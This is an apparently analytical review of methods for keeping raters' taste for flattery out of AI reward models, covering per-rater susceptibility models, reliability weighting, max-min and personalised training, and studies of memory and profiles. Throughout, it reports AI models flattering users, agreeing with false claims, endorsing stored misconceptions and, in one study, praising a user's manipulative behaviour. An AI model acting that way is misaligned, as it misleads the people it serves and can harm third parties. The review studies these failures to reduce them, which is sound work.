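All raters share the same quality scores. Rater i's susceptibility, s_i, is the amount by which one extra unit of flattery raises the log-odds. It is zero for someone indifferent to flattery and negative for someone who dislikes it.

Suppose the flattering response about the coffee van is 0.5 lower in quality than the candid one and one unit higher in flattery. A rater with a susceptibility of 0 chooses it 38% of the time, and one with a susceptibility of 1.2 chooses it 67%. If there are equal numbers of each kind of rater, the flattering response wins 52% of comparisons and a pooled reward puts it 0.09 ahead. Given enough labels, the susceptibility model would put it 0.5 behind.

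To use the model, a developer scores every response for flattery, collects many labels from each rater, and estimates the mean and spread of s_i along with the quality scores. The developer then sets s_i to zero for every rater, which leaves q as the reward.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental healthcare questions, provides a precedent for that last step. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a slope for each clinician who judged the answers, then drops both when it calculates the final preferences. Under this model, the answer that the question's writer favoured always ranked in the top three of five, which was not true under an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

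Setting s_i to zero can fail to remove the preference for flattery if q comes from an ordinary reward model, because the model's input is the whole response, including any flattery. If the average susceptibility is 0.4, the model could add 0.4 to q for each unit of flattery, so that s_i measures only how far each rater departs from the average. Its predictions would be just as accurate, but setting s_i to zero would leave the entire average preference for flattery in the reward. The developer can prevent this by requiring q to be equal for matched pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ only in flattery. Any preference between the two versions then has to go into s_i.

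### Measuring the flattery in a response

Developers would probably use an AI judge to score flattery, since people could not score millions of responses. Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excess praise is a good candidate because it subtracts the praise the user has earned.

Length can distort such scores. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that longer responses received higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and 0.55 on prompts where the user claimed authority. The judge may have raised scores for length itself, or praise may have made the responses longer. On prompts where users wanted flattery, the correlation was slightly negative, because the most sycophantic responses were short and gushing. Matched pairs of equal length would avoid the problem.

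Praise and agreement also need separate scores. To score agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grader that placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its classifications of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

Random errors in the flattery score make raters look less susceptible than they are. If only half the variation in the score reflects real flattery, the estimated effect will be roughly half its true size. A developer who then sets s_i to zero will remove only part of the influence of flattery, and the rest will stay in q.

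### What a single shared coefficient already does

A much simpler option is to replace s_i with one number for all raters, which doesn't require knowing who supplied each label. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, does this for style. It adds the difference in length and formatting between two responses to its Bradley–Terry regression, so a chatbot gets less credit for winning with long, heavily formatted answers. These adjusted ratings have been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

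Arena has also tried this with tone, using an AI judge to sort responses into five categories from very negative to very positive. Arena found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. When Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell in the rankings and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Arena warns that cheerful responses may also be better in other ways.

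A shared coefficient removes most of the average bias towards flattery. For the raters in the coffee-van example, matched pairs would give a shared coefficient of 0.55. Subtracting that from the pooled lead of 0.09 puts the flattering response 0.46 behind, very close to the true deficit of 0.5.

The rater-level model improves on a shared coefficient mainly when raters differ a lot. Suppose half of them have a susceptibility of +2.4 and half −1.6. The shared coefficient then shrinks, as pooled rewards do, and the estimated difference in quality shrinks with it, so the flattering response appears only 0.21 worse than the candid one. A rater-level model with enough data would still recover the true difference of 0.5.

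Modelling each rater's response to flattery can also identify raters whom it hardly affects. A developer could ask them to judge more of the responses that give personal advice, where flattery does the most damage, or find out whether they work differently from the other raters.

The shared coefficient largely accounts for susceptible raters who label more than their share, because it rises as they supply more of the labels. It corrects poorly when susceptible raters concentrate on certain topics. If raters with a susceptibility of 1.5 judge all the advice and indifferent raters judge an equal amount of code, matched pairs from both topics give a shared coefficient of about 0.66. Correcting by that amount leaves flattery with an advantage of 0.84 in advice and penalises it by 0.66 in code. A rater-level model avoids this, but so would a separate coefficient for each topic.

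### How many labels each rater must supply

Estimating one person's susceptibility takes many labels. If a rater's choices between matched pairs are close to even, and the two responses differ by one unit of flattery, the estimate of s_i from n pairs has a sampling variance of about 4/n. Reliability, the share of the variation among raters' estimates that reflects real differences, is then

reliability = τ² / (τ² + 4/n)

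where τ is the true spread of s_i, measured as a standard deviation. With an average susceptibility of 0.41, a spread of 0.3 would mean that about two thirds of raters choose the flattering version between 53% and 67% of the time.

| Matched pairs per rater | Sampling variance | Reliability if the spread is 0.3 | Reliability if the spread is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
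| 160 | 0.025 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

With 40 pairs and a spread of 0.3, more than half of the apparent variation among raters is chance.

A standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this to raters of AI responses, using a weight with the same formula as the reliability above. If the average susceptibility is 0.4 and a rater's estimate from 40 pairs is 1.0, the adjusted estimate is 0.4 + 0.47 × 0.6, or about 0.68. With 160 pairs it would be 0.87.

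Susceptibility is much easier to estimate for the whole group than for each rater. With 200 raters judging 40 pairs each, a developer could estimate the average susceptibility to within about 0.03, and a between-rater variance of 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to show that raters differ, even though most individual estimates would be poor.

Those figures assume that raters are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters at the same vendor share schedules, instructions and stress. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at only 0.1, they provide about as much information about the average as 48 independent raters would.

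Few public datasets come close to meeting these requirements. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed individual model rankings for just 115 active Chatbot Arena users. MultiPref is more promising because its 227 raters averaged about 184 labels each, though some supplied very few.

Most ordinary comparisons are also less informative than matched pairs. In the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the two responses differed in agreeableness in 30% to 60% of comparisons. If MultiPref is similar, its average rater has 55 to 110 useful labels. With a spread of 0.3, the reliability would be 0.55 to 0.71 at best. These are upper limits because the responses also differ in quality.

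### An estimate from Chatbot Arena

The closest thing to a real estimate of s_i comes from economics. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) treats Chatbot Arena's voters as consumers choosing between products. It analyses 85,257 votes with a mixed logit model, which assumes that people's tastes for a feature follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's mean and spread. One of the features is a positive tone, including compliments such as "insightful question".

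The mean taste for a positive tone was 0.19 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.31 between users. A user with the mean taste would choose the more positive of two otherwise similar responses about 55% of the time. When Caoui also let tastes vary with the prompt, the mean fell to 0.05 and the standard deviation rose to 0.43. On those figures, about 55% of users like a positive tone and 45% dislike it.

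The model without individual differences gave almost the same average, 0.18, as expected, since pooling should shrink the average very little when the spread is about 0.3. By contrast, the average preference for longer responses rose from 0.09 to 0.49 when the model allowed users to differ, with an estimated spread of 1.18. A few extremely long responses may account for part of that rise.

Caoui also found that users mostly agreed about the value of a capable model and differed more over tone, readability and formatting. This supports the idea that people differ more about flattery than about helpfulness in general.

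The estimated spread is uncertain, however, with a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.56. The full dataset has 241,768 comparisons from 164,754 users or sessions, about 1.5 each, and the 2025 data counts a returning user as a new person. With so few choices per person, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curve and on how often users rejected both responses. Positive tone is also much broader than flattery, since a cheerful answer may not praise anyone.

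### Existing ways to model raters

Statisticians have modelled individual raters since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise two later approaches designed for subjective judgments. Davani and colleagues modelled annotators separately and found that this could work better than majority voting. Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, which predicts how particular people would judge an item and lets the developer choose whose predicted judgments count. In principle, a developer could choose a jury of people who are hard to flatter.

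Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagree, but the method does not link the disagreement to particular raters.

Variational preference learning, from 2024, models individuals. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes how its encoder condenses several of a person's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model then uses to score new responses for that person.

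Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this often fails without an obvious sign. The reward model can predict many choices from the responses alone, so it learns to ignore the list and becomes an ordinary pooled reward model. Kim and Kim detected this by reversing all of a user's choices and finding that the list stayed the same in the failed models, even though the reversed choices expressed the opposite tastes. Their method trains the encoder to produce an opposite list for opposite choices.

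The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted correctly with an eight-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Two types of user, one prompt about pets | Two types of user, varied prompts | Four types of user, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Distributional | 61.0% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Variational | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

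On varied prompts, variational preference learning did no better than pooling. The swap-guided method helped most with four types of user, but these users were all simulated. In the varied prompts, for example, one type always preferred the response GPT-4 had scored higher for honesty. Real differences in susceptibility are probably smaller and less consistent, and so harder to find.

Other successors address different weaknesses. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user's tastes as a range of possibilities and gives ambiguous choices less weight. It predicted preferences better than pooling or variational preference learning on every dataset tested. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few examples.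 Variational preference learning requires a record of which rater supplied each label, so *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) offers a method for anonymous labels.

These methods aim to predict what each person likes, so a good prediction for a susceptible person includes their liking for flattery. Removing that liking from the prediction would be difficult because the learned list of numbers mixes all of a person's tastes together, and there may be no single number for flattery that a developer could set to zero. The susceptibility model is cruder but has a separate term for flattery.

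Raj's method is even simpler. It leaves the reward model unchanged and learns how each rater converts its scores into ratings from 0 to 100, using an offset for the rater's generosity and a slope for how much of the scale they use. For 1,394 participants in PRISM, it predicted ratings with 8.6% less error than a single conversion for everyone. The error was still 7.6% lower when Raj fitted the conversions to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, so raters' habits seem fairly stable over the period of the study. Demographic traits explained almost none of the differences between raters.

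Most of the improvement came from the offset, which reflects how generously a person rates, not how susceptible they are to flattery. The method also left the share of correctly predicted choices at 68%, because raising or stretching all of a person's scores does not change their order. It needed at least five ratings per person to beat the single conversion, and even with all the data it made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

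### Why reliability weighting could favour flattery

Another group of methods gives more weight to raters who seem reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common version that multiplies the whole difference in reward by a number for each rater:

log-odds = β_i × [r(A) − r(B)]

A careful rater has a high β_i, and one who clicks at random has a β_i near zero. A low β_i weakens every preference, while s_i changes only the response to flattery. A full model would include both, because without β_i a careless rater might appear hard to flatter.

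*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) updates Dawid and Skene's approach for preference training. The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. It estimates these preferences from the labels, scores each rater by how well their labels match the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

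The method improved most results on two automated benchmarks. On one of them, it raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very little, which shows that sparse data can easily make a rater look unusual.

This approach could make sycophancy worse. If four out of five raters prefer the flattering response in most pairs, the method will probably treat flattery as the true preference and the fifth rater as unreliable. The raters whose judgments a developer most wants would then have less influence than in a simple pooled reward.

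Ghafouri and colleagues suggest judging raters by their own consistency instead. They would check whether a rater gives the same answer on another day, with different wording or with the responses in a different order, and give inconsistent raters less weight. This would not penalize raters who consistently disagree with the majority. But someone who always chooses the flattering response is also consistent, so the measure cannot distinguish strong susceptibility from good judgment.

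Huang and colleagues, Raj, and Kim and Kim did not test whether their methods affect sycophancy. No public experiment seems to have estimated raters' susceptibility to flattery, removed its effect from the reward, and then measured how much the trained model flattered or agreed with users.

### Separating flattery from taste, belief and error

The main objection to the susceptibility model is that s_i may measure something other than susceptibility to flattery. A high s_i might reflect a reasonable preference for warmth, a mistaken belief that the rater shares with the user, or ignorance of the facts. Setting s_i to zero would then make the trained model colder, or correct for ignorance while mislabelling it as susceptibility to flattery.

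Prompts with known answers can separate these explanations. Shapira and colleagues define the bias behind sycophancy as a preference for whatever view the user has signalled, not for one side of a debate. Developers can therefore write two versions of each prompt, one in which the user says that muscle turns into fat without exercise and one in which the user says that it does not. In both versions, the rater chooses between a response that states the myth and one that states the truth.

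| Rater | User states the myth | User rejects the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts and follows them | Chooses the truth | Chooses the truth |
| Believes the myth | Chooses the myth | Chooses the myth |
| Favours agreement with the user | Chooses the myth | Chooses the truth |
| Does not know and guesses | Either | Either |

Without the second version, a developer could not tell a rater who believes the myth from one who favours agreement. Real raters will be mixtures of these types, so the developer would need many such prompts per person. To stop people from noticing the pattern, the developer would also need to show the two versions to different raters or leave a long gap between them.

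Measuring the effect of praise requires a further variation. Suppose a rater chooses the false response 20% of the time when neither response contains praise, and 45% of the time when the false one praises the user. The praise has added 1.19 to the log-odds of choosing the false response. A rater who does not know the answer would choose the false response about half the time without praise, and that share would not change with praise if it has no effect on them.

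Pairs in which both responses are correct show how much a rater likes praise when it doesn't come with an error. If the same rater chooses the praising response in 60% of those pairs, praise adds only 0.41 to the log-odds of choosing a response. The susceptibility model assumes that praise adds the same amount in every pair, so it predicts that praise would raise the rater's choice of the false response from 20% to just 27%. A rise to 45% would suggest that praise also makes the rater worse at spotting errors, and the model would need an extra term for that.

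The developer can measure a rater's taste for warmth by adding pairs in which one response is kind without praising anything, such as one that acknowledges that starting a business is stressful. A rater who likes kindness and praise equally may simply want a friendly chatbot. A rater who likes only praise, or who likes it more when it hides a mistake, is a stronger candidate for correction.

Such pairs are hard to write. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 user messages, each meant to pressure a chatbot through one tactic, such as flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. Two AI judges checked a sample of 210. Both recognised the intended tactic in 76% of the messages, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23%. Adding praise to a response could likewise make it warmer, longer or more confident, so people would need to check that the two versions differ only as intended.

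With separate coefficients, a developer could, for example, keep the raters' average liking for kindness and earned praise in the reward, while setting the coefficients for excess praise and agreement with errors to zero. The developer cannot choose which effects to remove on statistical grounds alone, because raters may sincerely want the praise that the developer removes.

Each coefficient also needs its own pairs. At 160 pairs each, measuring one person's response to praise, warmth and agreement would take 480 comparisons. It would take far less labelling to give a panel of a few hundred raters about 40 pairs of each kind, estimate the averages and the spread, and fit individual coefficients only if the spread was large.

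## Keeping rewards separate for groups or individuals

A developer who knows which rater supplied each label can fit a separate reward for each person or group instead of blending all the labels into one. The developer can then combine these disaggregated rewards by an explicit rule to train one assistant for everyone, or train a different assistant for each group. This approach treats raters' taste for flattery as a real preference, whereas the susceptibility model removes it from the reward. Keeping rewards separate can therefore either reduce sycophancy or make it worse.

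### One assistant for people who disagree

In this example, 80% of raters have log-odds of +0.75 for preferring the flattering response, and 20% have log-odds of −4. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the two groups, with the candid response scored at zero for everyone.

| Rule | Flattering response | Candid response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% of raters | 20% of raters | Flattering |
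| Highest average log-odds | −0.2 | 0 | Candid |
| Best for the worst-off group (max-min) | −4 | 0 | Candid |

A majority vote ignores how strong people's preferences are. The other two rules compare the strength of different people's preferences, so their results depend heavily on how accurately the developer can measure that strength. If the minority's log-odds were −2.9 instead of −4, the average would favour flattery. The minority would then pick the flattering response about 5% of the time instead of 2%. Over 40 comparisons, that is about two flattering choices per person instead of one or none.

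The comparison also assumes, as Gölz and colleagues do, that the same log-odds reflect the same strength of feeling in everyone. If the minority are just more careful raters, and their log-odds are twice the majority's for the same strength of feeling, their −4 is equivalent to the majority's −2, and the average becomes +0.2 in favour of flattery.

Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights or show that log-odds from a labelling task measure utility.

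The max-min rule comes from the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought it into preference training. An added difficulty is that the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Moving a group's zero point can change which group looks worst off.

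Suppose the developer scores the flattering response at zero instead. Candour is then worth −0.75 to the majority and +4 to the minority. The worst score is −0.75 under candour and 0 under flattery, so the max-min rule now selects flattery. With a starting model that flatters 30% of the time and β = 5, scoring candour at zero produces a model that almost never flatters, while scoring flattery at zero produces one that flatters 95% of the time. The developer could also set each group's zero at its average score for the starting model. Any change in the amount of flattery would then push one group below zero, so the model would stay at 30%.

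The labels are identical in all three cases, so a developer needs a moral argument to choose between them, such as that everyone is owed a candid answer, or that nobody should end up with a model they like less than the original.

One rule that falls between averaging and max-min multiplies people's utilities together. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both responses average 2, but the first has the higher product. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) finds that errors shrink at the same rate under all three rules as the data grows, so ease of learning is no reason to prefer one.

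More informative labels would at least make strength of preference easier to measure. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of rater. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But hurried people tend to favour praise, so a developer might mistake a hasty choice of a flattering response for a strong preference.

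### Tests of max-min training

To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues' method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters' labels, and repeats the assignment and retraining. During policy training, it repeatedly identifies the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

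In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with opposing tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. On one set of preferences, the policy trained with a single reward on the unequal groups beat the starting model in 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards, compared with 56% for the max-min policy. Part of this difference may come from the data, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users in their clustering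 experiment as evenly split. A policy trained with a single reward on equal groups reached 53%, and with only 50 test prompts, the three-point gap between it and the max-min policy could easily be due to chance.

Flattery is a harder case than film reviews. A review can satisfy both groups by being positive and short, but a response cannot both accept the sales target of 300 cups a day and question it. If people disagree about whether they want to hear that the plan will fail, any response chosen by max-min will disappoint someone. If they disagree only about tone, a kind but honest response might satisfy both groups.

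Max-min also works poorly for small minorities. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once it made up about 20% of raters. Smaller minorities supplied too few labels for the method to learn their reward accurately enough to protect them.

Their own method learns a common set of features from all the raters, then only a few weights for each group. In the coffee-van example, everyone's labels could help the model recognise praise and spot an unrealistic sales target, while each group's labels would determine how much praise counts. The method improved win rates by up to 20% over max-min with fully separate rewards. The tests covered sentiment, mathematics and single-turn dialogue, but did not measure sycophancy.

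### A separate model for each group

If each group gets its own model, the developer no longer has to compare preferences across people. The next table shows how often users would receive flattery if they resemble the raters whose labels trained their model. It uses the same starting model and training strength.

| Raters' log-odds | One pooled model | Separate models, by group | Separate models, overall |
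|---|---|---|---|
| All at +0.4 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Half at +2.4, half at −1.6 | 50% | Over 99% and under 1% | 50% |
| 80% at +0.75, 20% at −4 | 52% | 95% and under 1% | 76% |
| 80% at −0.75, 20% at +4 | 14% | 1% and over 99% | 21% |

In the third row, the minority goes from receiving flattery about half the time to almost never receiving it. The majority goes from 52% to 95%, because other users' labels no longer lower its reward for flattery. The overall share of flattery rises from 52% to 76%. In the second row, the overall share stays the same, but half the users receive flattery almost every time.

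Separate models also enlarge small differences between people. In the earlier split, half the raters choose flattery 55% of the time and half choose it 65% of the time. Models trained separately on the two groups would flatter 54% and 90% of the time. With the same starting share and training strength, Caoui's estimates for positive tone in Chatbot Arena imply that a user one standard deviation below the mean would get a model that uses a positive tone 19% of the time, and a user one standard deviation above the mean would get one that uses it 84% of the time.

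Training would enlarge errors in the same way. With 40 comparisons per person, the typical error in someone's estimated susceptibility is about as large as the spread Caoui found. Some users would get a highly flattering model only because they happened to pick the flattering response a few more times than they usually would.

Newer methods train one model that behaves differently for different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, allow the groups to overlap, so a user can count as both a student and a small-business owner. They point out that serving people separately can do better than any shared policy. If half the users value only response A and half value only response B, a shared policy satisfies people half the time on average, while a policy given each user's type can always satisfy them.

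They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single policy for that group would have provided 8% more satisfaction than their method. For a standard method that ignores groups, the figure was 28%.

By this standard, the model that flatters its fans 95% of the time succeeds, because it gives people what they choose. Coffee is a favourable test of the standard because people know whether they like a coffee once they have drunk it. But someone who reads praise for a business plan cannot yet tell whether the advice was good.

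Training can also undo some of the separation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, scores several responses to a prompt and rescales each score using the average and spread of the batch. According to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), this rescaling pulls the model towards dominant or more sharply defined preferences when users differ. The paper proposes a personalised version to address this. If praise produces clear, consistent rewards and candour produces noisier ones, ordinary rescaling might favour the people who like praise.

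### Profiles, memory and agreement

Commercial assistants already adapt to individuals without a separate reward for each user. They can store facts about a user, condense old conversations into a profile, and include that profile with each new question. Several studies have tested whether this makes models more agreeable.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or profiles made from them, and asked for advice on disputes from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used. The forum had always judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the poster was wrong.

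| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile had a larger effect on three of the models than the much longer conversation it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalise may matter more than the information about the user. A synthetic conversation with nothing about the user also made some models more agreeable, Llama 4 Scout by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.

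The increase did not depend significantly on the user's gender or politics, or, in the two models the researchers checked, on how accurately the model had inferred the user's personality. With 38 participants, the study could have missed moderate differences. Still, the models seem to have become more agreeable in general, regardless of whether the user wanted agreement. In the calculation above, by contrast, people who dislike flattery receive less of it.

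Participants rated political explanations as about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, when the model had correctly inferred their politics. The conversation by itself had no significant effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with synthetic users and 14 models. Each message made a claim, and the researchers measured how often the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised that rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

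Adding a profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. However, the messages had been written for particular users, so a matching profile was also more relevant to the question, which may have made some doubtful claims seem more reasonable.

Adding about 32,000 tokens of unrelated questions on science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate of agreement by 1.5 points, so long context alone did not increase it. A conversation of the same length containing personal material raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the material came from a different user. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

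The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14% of those that signalled a lot. This may be the closest these tests come to showing that models give people the response they appear to want. However, the grader considered openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate, which may have widened the difference.

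Other benchmarks suggest that how a system stores memories affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving the model the old conversation, in cases where the user had expressed a misconception. The memory systems made models more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. One possible reason is that a short note may keep the user's belief but drop the discussion that cast doubt on it.

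In *PersistBench* (2026), most models endorsed beliefs stored in memory on nearly every test. The average failure rate was highest for financial questions, at 99%. Switching off the memories reduced failures substantially. Rates this close to 100% make it hard to compare models or users. Because the tests put a relevant belief in memory, the rates also do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

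None of these studies trained a model on separate rewards. They show that information about a user can increase agreement even when the developer has not asked for agreement, so a developer who also personalises the reward may add to this effect.

### Users who want approval for bad behaviour

A personalised assistant would also serve people who want support for treating others badly. Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, tested how four models respond to users with "Dark Triad" traits, namely Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy, at levels below a clinical disorder. They wrote 192 messages in which a user described something they had done, ranging from morally ambiguous to seriously harmful, and asked for approval.

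The models corrected the user in 90% of responses and reinforced the behaviour in 4%. Most of the rest were ambivalent. The models failed more often when the behaviour was less serious. Qwen3-Next reinforced none of the most serious behaviour but 23% of the least serious. In one message, a user told their parents about a brother's risky investments and a sister's impulsive spending, and suggested that this was why the parents trusted the user more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the user's motives, while Qwen3-Next called the behaviour healthy and mature.

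These results are encouraging for models without personalisation, but the study used invented users, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the messages. Henestrosa and colleagues warn that people may come to prefer models that reinforce their behaviour. A user who switches from Claude to Qwen3-Next for this reason gets much the same result as one whose assistant learned from their clicks. Keeping one pooled reward at each company would not prevent such switching.

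### Whether people should get the style they choose

One side of the dispute holds that adults are entitled to choose how an assistant speaks to them. Some people work better with encouragement, and others find it irritating. A pooled reward imposes a compromise on both groups, and a developer who overrides their choices has to claim to know their interests better than they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues are concerned about sycophancy, but they also say that a model should respect genuine preferences. Jain and colleagues cite several proposals for aligning models with individual users' values, including one in which users guide the model themselves.

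The other side argues that approval in the moment is a poor guide to what is good for someone. Du and colleagues argue that constant validation may encourage people to rely too heavily on AI and weaken their independent judgment. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice made people surer that they were right in a conflict, which supports part of this concern. The experiments also show that sycophancy can harm people other than the user. A user may be entitled to risk their own savings on a coffee van, but the friend they have quarrelled with never agreed to an assistant that always takes the user's side.

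Defenders of choice can reply that people freely pick partisan newspapers and indulgent friends, and that the long-term harms Du and colleagues describe are mostly predictions so far. A company that decides which preferences count may also serve its own interests. Critics can answer that people often do not know what they are choosing. Participants in several experiments described sycophantic chatbots as objective, so their preference for them was partly based on a mistake.

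The argument from autonomy depends largely on what counts as a choice. A user may select "be blunt with me" in the settings and later click thumbs-up on a flattering response. A system that learns from clicks will follow the thumbs-up. But the argument supports following the setting at least as well, because the user chose it deliberately and knew what it meant. It gives little support to inferring a taste for flattery from clicks and acting on it without telling the user. To find out which choice users stand by, developers could show them both kinds of response again some weeks later, once the users know how the advice turned out.

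### Personalising tone without changing the content

Both sides could accept an assistant that adapts its tone to the user but gives everyone the same facts and assessment. It might tell one user that opening a café is an exciting idea but that 300 cups a day is unrealistic for that street, and tell another only that 300 cups a day is unrealistic there. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that one training procedure can combine several objectives by different rules for different groups. In principle, a developer could vary the weight on warmth between groups and keep the weight on accuracy fixed.

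Rewarding tone can also change content, because the two tend to go together in what models already write. Suppose half of the starting model's responses are warm, and 45% of the warm ones endorse the plan, compared with 15% of the plain ones. If we then train the model for a user whose reward adds 0.75 for warmth and nothing for endorsement, with β = 5, about 98% of responses become warm, and overall endorsement rises from 30% to 44%.

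Two findings suggest that this happens in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained on the criteria for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria rewarded the opposite values. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce this effect, and 20 random values had effects in both directions.

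Tone and content can also be varied separately, as both Vennemeyer and colleagues and Sun and Wang did with praise and agreement. A developer could have the assistant finalise its assessment before it sees the user's profile, then adapt only the wording to the user. In the example, endorsement would stay at 30% however warm the responses became. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the related suggestion of withholding profiles or summarising them differently when a question calls for correction.

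No public study seems to have trained an assistant on individual tone preferences while trying to keep its assessments unchanged, and then checked whether they did stay the same. A basic test would give the same business plan to users with very different profiles, compare the verdicts, and check what users took away from the response. Henestrosa and colleagues found that Llama 3.3's corrections scored about eight times as high for caring as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and they note that nobody yet knows whether such gentle corrections work. Two users could read the same warning about the café-lined street, one with encouragement and one without, and only one might remember that they would need to sell 300 cups a day.
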